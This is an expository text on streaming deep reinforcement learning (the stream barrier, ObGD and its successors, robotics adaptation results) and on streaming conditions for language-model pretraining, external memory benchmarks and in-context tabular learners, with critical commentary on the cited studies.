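When researchers replaced tables of values with deep networks, they mostly gave up streaming. DQN, the best-known method for Atari games, stores up to a million steps and trains on random mini-batches of them. PPO, a common method for robots, collects perhaps 2,048 steps, trains on them several times and then discards them, a small-scale form of incremental batch training. Researchers call both "batch" methods, although the agents keep acting while they learn.

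In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) argue that preventing instability is a more important reason to use batches than the usual one, efficient use of data and hardware. Errors from single steps vary greatly in size and direction, and a batch averages them out. When they reduced the buffer and batch of DQN, PPO and SAC (a replay method for continuous movements) to one step each, all three performed poorly. A classic streaming method did even worse, and on two simulated walking tasks its weights diverged even with a step size of $10^{-11}$. Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the *stream barrier*.

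The barrier doesn't appear everywhere. Neither classic Q-learning nor the one-step version of DQN failed on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, so a researcher who had tested only on those games might not have noticed it.

### The remedy

Elsayed and colleagues combined several known techniques with a new rule for the step size. One of the old techniques is the *eligibility trace*, a fading sum of past gradients:

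$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla v(s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\, z_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the trace multiplies each past gradient by 0.792 at every step, so a situation from ten steps ago still counts for about 10% of its original contribution. An unexpected reward therefore corrects the estimates for several recent situations at once, without any stored examples. The trace stores one number per model parameter, however long the stream runs.

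Traces can also grow large and make the updates explode. The new rule therefore tries to prevent *overshooting*, in which an update corrects an error so strongly that its sign flips. In the example above, the estimate should rise from 10 towards 12.88, and an update that moved it to 15 would overshoot. Testing for this exactly means trying an update, recomputing the error and perhaps trying again. *Overshooting-bounded gradient descent* (ObGD) uses a cheap approximation instead:

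$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{\max\left(1,\ \alpha\kappa\max(1,|\delta_t|)\,\|z_t\|_1\right)}$$

Here $\|z_t\|_1$ is the sum of the trace's absolute values and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the rule is. Take $\alpha = 1$, $\kappa = 2$ and a trace that sums to 50. An error of 0.5 gives a step size of 0.01, and an error of 5 gives 0.002. The changes to all the weights add up to 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. They can never exceed $1/\kappa$, so one freak reward cannot wreck the network. (The derivation assumes that gradients differ little between neighbouring situations, so it doesn't strictly rule out overshooting.)

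The agent also standardises its observations with a running mean and variance, scales its rewards in a similar way, and normalises the signals inside each layer. It starts with 90% of its weights at zero. This *sparse initialisation* is meant to reduce interference, where an update for one situation disturbs what the network uses in others.

The step-size rule contributed most. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced it with a carefully tuned Adam optimiser, the agent stopped improving. It also stopped improving without the scaling of observations and rewards. Removing layer normalisation hurt performance badly, while removing sparse initialisation only slowed learning.

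### Results against batch methods

In the 2024 experiments, the streaming agent needed fewer steps than PPO to learn three of four simulated movement tasks. Over 20 million steps, it kept improving, while PPO got worse on every task tested. On Atari, after 200 million frames per game, streaming Q-learning beat DQN on nine games and lost on six.

A 2026 revision of the paper reports a much broader test and replaces ObGD, because dividing by the sum of the whole trace makes each weight's step smaller as the network grows. For each weight separately, the new optimiser divides the proposed change $u$ by $v$, a slowly decaying record of the largest recent change. It updates this record with $v \leftarrow \max(\beta v, |u|)$, so no weight can move by more than the step size.

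The table gives median scores for two of the revised agents and their competitors. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random actions, and 1 is the best result that any method or buffer size in the comparison achieved on the same task.

| | 58 Atari games | 50 movement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming, with the remedy | 0.975 | 0.519 |
| Classic streaming | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| Batch methods cut to one step | under 0.001 (DQN) | 0.072 (PPO), 0.044 (SAC) |
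| Batch methods, full size | 0.662 (DQN) | 1.0 (better of PPO and SAC) |

The remedy clearly overcomes the stream barrier. It used one prescribed configuration for each set of tasks, while the classic streaming methods and the one-step versions each had their best of 30 configurations on every task. Whether it matches batch learning depends on which batch method it is compared with. DQN dates from the mid-2010s, and later replay methods score far higher on Atari. On the movement tasks, the streaming agent reached only about half the best batch score. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though the comparison is somewhat harsh because it takes whichever of two batch methods did better on each task.

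Streaming has a clearer advantage when conditions change. Elsayed and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every two million steps. The streaming agent recovered after each switch and improved over repeated visits to each friction level. SAC didn't do this with any of the seven buffer sizes they tried, from one step to a million. Outdated examples can't fully explain the difference, because by the middle of each period even the million-step buffer contains only examples from the current friction level, and much smaller buffers didn't help SAC match the streaming agent either.

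The revised paper describes an agent that learns a version of Pong from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory. The agent's network has 4,539 weights. At four bytes per number, the weights, the trace and the optimiser's record take about 54 KB, and the statistics for 2,048 inputs take another 16 KB, which matches the reported total of about 70 KB. By comparison, a replay buffer with a million of the game's small frames would need about 1 GB.

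### Successors

ObGD only limits steps that are too large. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, also enlarge steps that are too small. They decide how much the prediction should change and then solve for the step size. To remove a fraction $\eta$ of the error, ignoring traces, the step size is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\|\nabla v(s_t)\|_2^2}$$

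If the estimate is 4, the target is 10 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the estimate should rise to 4.6. A rise of about 0.6 takes a step size of 0.001 when the squared gradient length is 100, and 0.00001 when it is 10,000. A similar rule adjusts how much an action's probability changes.

Sharifnassab and colleagues report that the method often performs on par with replay methods. They note that its step size depends on the current example, so some examples have more influence than others. On a stable supervised stream, this can change the solution the learner converges to. They consider that acceptable in control problems, where the targets change anyway.

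Reward also gives an agent little information about what the pixels on a screen mean. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) adds a second task, in which the network predicts its own future internal representations. The extra task made training unstable because consecutive frames are so similar, so the paper also changes how the two tasks' gradients combine. The resulting method beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games and still trained on a few CPU cores.

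### Robots that have to adapt

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, 2026) starts with robots already trained in simulation with PPO, because learning to walk from scratch on a stream is slow. A simulated four-legged robot first walked under familiar conditions for 500,000 steps. Then conditions changed abruptly, for example because a leg stuck, and the robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers froze the weights and measured success over 50 attempts.

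The table gives each method's best and average success rates after the change, over five runs. AdaptiveObGD is a version of ObGD that also scales the step for each weight.

| | Stuck leg, best | Stuck leg, average | Shifted goals, best | Shifted goals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6% | – | 0% | – |
| Streaming, Adam | 19% | 8% | 11% | 3% |
| Streaming, ObGD | 94% | 64% | 81% | 31% |
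| Streaming, AdaptiveObGD | 97% | 75% | 66% | 18% |
| The same with layer normalisation | 86% | 54% | 85% | 44% |
| Batch PPO | 41% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Batch PPO, no familiar period | 49% | 16% | 9% | 1% |

The averages are more informative than the best scores, because each best score is the highest of about 150 noisy tests. A robot whose true success rate stayed at 50% would probably score nearly 70% in at least one of them. Streaming with ObGD beats batch PPO by a wide margin on both measures.

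It's less clear that streaming itself caused the better results. The PPO agents used Adam, and the streaming agent also failed when it used Adam. Nobody tested PPO with a bounded step size, so the optimiser may explain most of the difference. A third scenario, a slippery floor, gave similar overall results, but its reported friction coefficient was −1.8, which is physically impossible.

The method transferred poorly to handling objects. With the settings from the walking experiments, the agents' behaviour tended to collapse even before anything had changed, so Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune them extensively. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a new place reached 78% at best and then declined to around 20%. A humanoid with impaired joints averaged 12% at moving a box, compared with 8% for the robot that had stopped learning. The researchers didn't test whether the adapted robots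 could still do the original task.

On simpler problems, streaming methods have also worked without pretraining. According to Vitchutripop and colleagues, Vasan and others trained a robot arm from scratch to reach and a Roomba to navigate in 2024. The 2026 revision by Elsayed and colleagues adds a robot with eight joints that uses camera images to learn to face a given direction. In this case, a frozen, pretrained network reduces each image to 384 numbers, and only the layers after it learn from the stream.

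### Is pretraining a single pass?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in a collection of text so large that the model sees most of it about once. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, processed some 300 billion tokens from several sources. It saw less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

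The loss on each new batch therefore resembles a prequential error, since the model predicts the text before training on it. Because the text is shuffled, the reasoning behind progressive validation applies, and the loss is a fair estimate of how well the current model would predict other text from the same sources. The estimate is too optimistic when documents are repeated or when the text includes near-copies of web pages the model has already seen.

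Language-model pretraining does not meet other streaming conditions. GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens, so the model was updated only about 94,000 times. Updating after every passage of 2,048 tokens would have required 146 million updates. Developers also keep the whole collection on disk and can spend weeks training on it. The model can be used at any point during training, but a copy from halfway through tends to be worse than a model whose training was planned to end there, because the step size usually follows a schedule with a fixed endpoint.

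The most important difference is that pretraining data is shuffled, which mixes text from different years and subjects. A low pretraining loss is therefore no evidence that the model could learn this year's news without forgetting last year's. Pretraining does show how well a model can learn from one pass when examples are plentiful and well mixed. The single pass over shuffled ImageNet, with far fewer examples, gave a much worse result.

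### Language models with a changing memory

After training, a language model's weights usually stay fixed, but a system built around it can still learn. It can place recent examples in the *context*, the text the model reads before answering, or save them in an external store and retrieve them later. Saving an example to the store is then an update. An evaluation should count the store and the context as well as the weights toward memory, and both writing and searching toward time.

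| Streaming condition | Pretraining | Fixed model with a store |
|---|---|---|
| Each item arrives once | Mostly | Yes, but the store may keep a copy |
| Items arrive one at a time | No | Yes |
| Items keep their natural order | No | Yes |
| Limited memory | No | The context is limited, the store often isn't |
| Ready at any time | Partly | Yes |
| Limited time per item | No | As long as users will wait |

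Catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense can't happen because no weights change, but the system can still fail to retrieve what it stored, or retrieve an outdated version of it.

*StreamBench* (2024) was an early test of this kind. It gave language-model agents a sequence of tasks, such as writing database queries, and after each answer revealed only whether the answer was right. This feedback is closer to a reward than to a label, because an agent that answers wrongly doesn't see the correct answer. Agents could save past attempts as examples for later tasks, and saving only the correct attempts worked better than also saving the wrong ones.

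*Neuromem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests recall instead of skill. It presents insertions and questions in chronological order, so a system can answer only from what it has stored so far. Many earlier tests let a system store the whole conversation before the first question. Neuromem scores answers at five points in the stream by *F1*, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

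On LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, scores fell as the history grew. A simple queue dropped from 0.169 to 0.094, and the best store, which combines a keyword index with a search by meaning, dropped from 0.411 to 0.358. Zhang and colleagues call such a decline a universal law of external memory, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Later questions may be harder, for instance because they draw on more of the conversation, and scores would then fall even with perfect retrieval. Comparing each score with that of a model given exactly the relevant passages, much as Omega-all uses an offline model, would separate the effect of worse retrieval from that of harder questions.

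The results on the resources these systems need are more useful. Many systems call a language model to tidy up what they store or to improve search. The table shows how such steps affected one store, a queue of conversation segments. The F1 scores are averages over the five rounds.

| Added step | F1 without | F1 with | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise before storing | 0.342 | 0.343 | 146 ms | 580 ms |
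| Rewrite as subject–relation–object facts | 0.342 | 0.131 | 146 ms | 1,552 ms |
| Let a model resolve contradictions | 0.341 | 0.342 | under 1 ms | 1,983 ms |
| Let old items decay, by a fixed rule | 0.341 | 0.342 | under 1 ms | 61 ms |
| Reduce the question to keywords | 0.341 | 0.099 | 161 ms | 1,117 ms |
| Split the question into parts | 0.341 | 0.328 | 161 ms | 2,209 ms |

Storing the conversation verbatim and searching it with the original question worked as well as any other method and took a fraction of the time. Rewriting the conversation as bare facts hurt answers to questions about time the most, presumably because it removed words like "last week".

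Most of these experiments used a language model that is small by current standards, with about a billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra steps. Zhang and colleagues checked this in two cases. With the much stronger Qwen-Plus, rewriting still cut F1 from 0.389 to 0.163 on a different store. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, searching with several versions of each question scored 0.303, compared with 0.296 for a simple rule, but added 1.3 seconds.

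Neuromem measures how long a system takes but doesn't enforce a time limit. Each request waits until the system has finished the previous one, as in the ordinary test-then-train loop, so a slow system loses no messages. This is reasonable for a chat in which people write a line every half minute, because a 1.5-second insertion can finish before the next line arrives. A two-second search is more of a nuisance because the user is waiting for the result. An assistant that reads all of a company's messages would need a test in which new messages keep arriving while the system is still processing earlier ones.

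### Streams in the context window

Tabular foundation models work on the same principle with rows of numbers instead of conversations. Verma and colleagues gave theirs the most recent labelled examples. In a January 2026 workshop paper, *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models*, Lourenço, Gama and colleagues argue that a learner should choose its examples more carefully, by compressing the stream into a small *sketch* as it arrives.

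They argue that streaming decision trees forget too. New leaves of a Hoeffding tree start with empty counts, so if a class has stopped appearing by the time a leaf is created, that leaf has no record of the class and can't predict it. A fixed model that rereads the examples in the sketch for every prediction loses the ability to predict a class only when the sketch drops the last example of that class.

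The designer then has to decide which rows to keep. Recent rows help the model follow a change, and older rows help if earlier conditions return. Near-duplicates waste space. With room for 1,000 rows, a learner might keep the latest 500 and fill the rest with rows spread across everything older. It could also keep a larger store and pick the rows that resemble each new input, but it would then have to search the store before every prediction.

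The workshop paper proposes this approach without testing it. Lourenço and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which TabPFN with a simple sketch beat the tree ensembles ARF and SRP on seven common streams. Three of these were Electricity, Forest Covertype and poker hands, where repeated labels can give the no-change rule a high score, and a sketch that includes the latest rows gives the model those labels. The other four, which include Rialto and the smart meters, are better evidence. Researchers would need to add hold-out tests on conditions that no longer appear in the stream to find out whether a sketch also preserves old knowledge.
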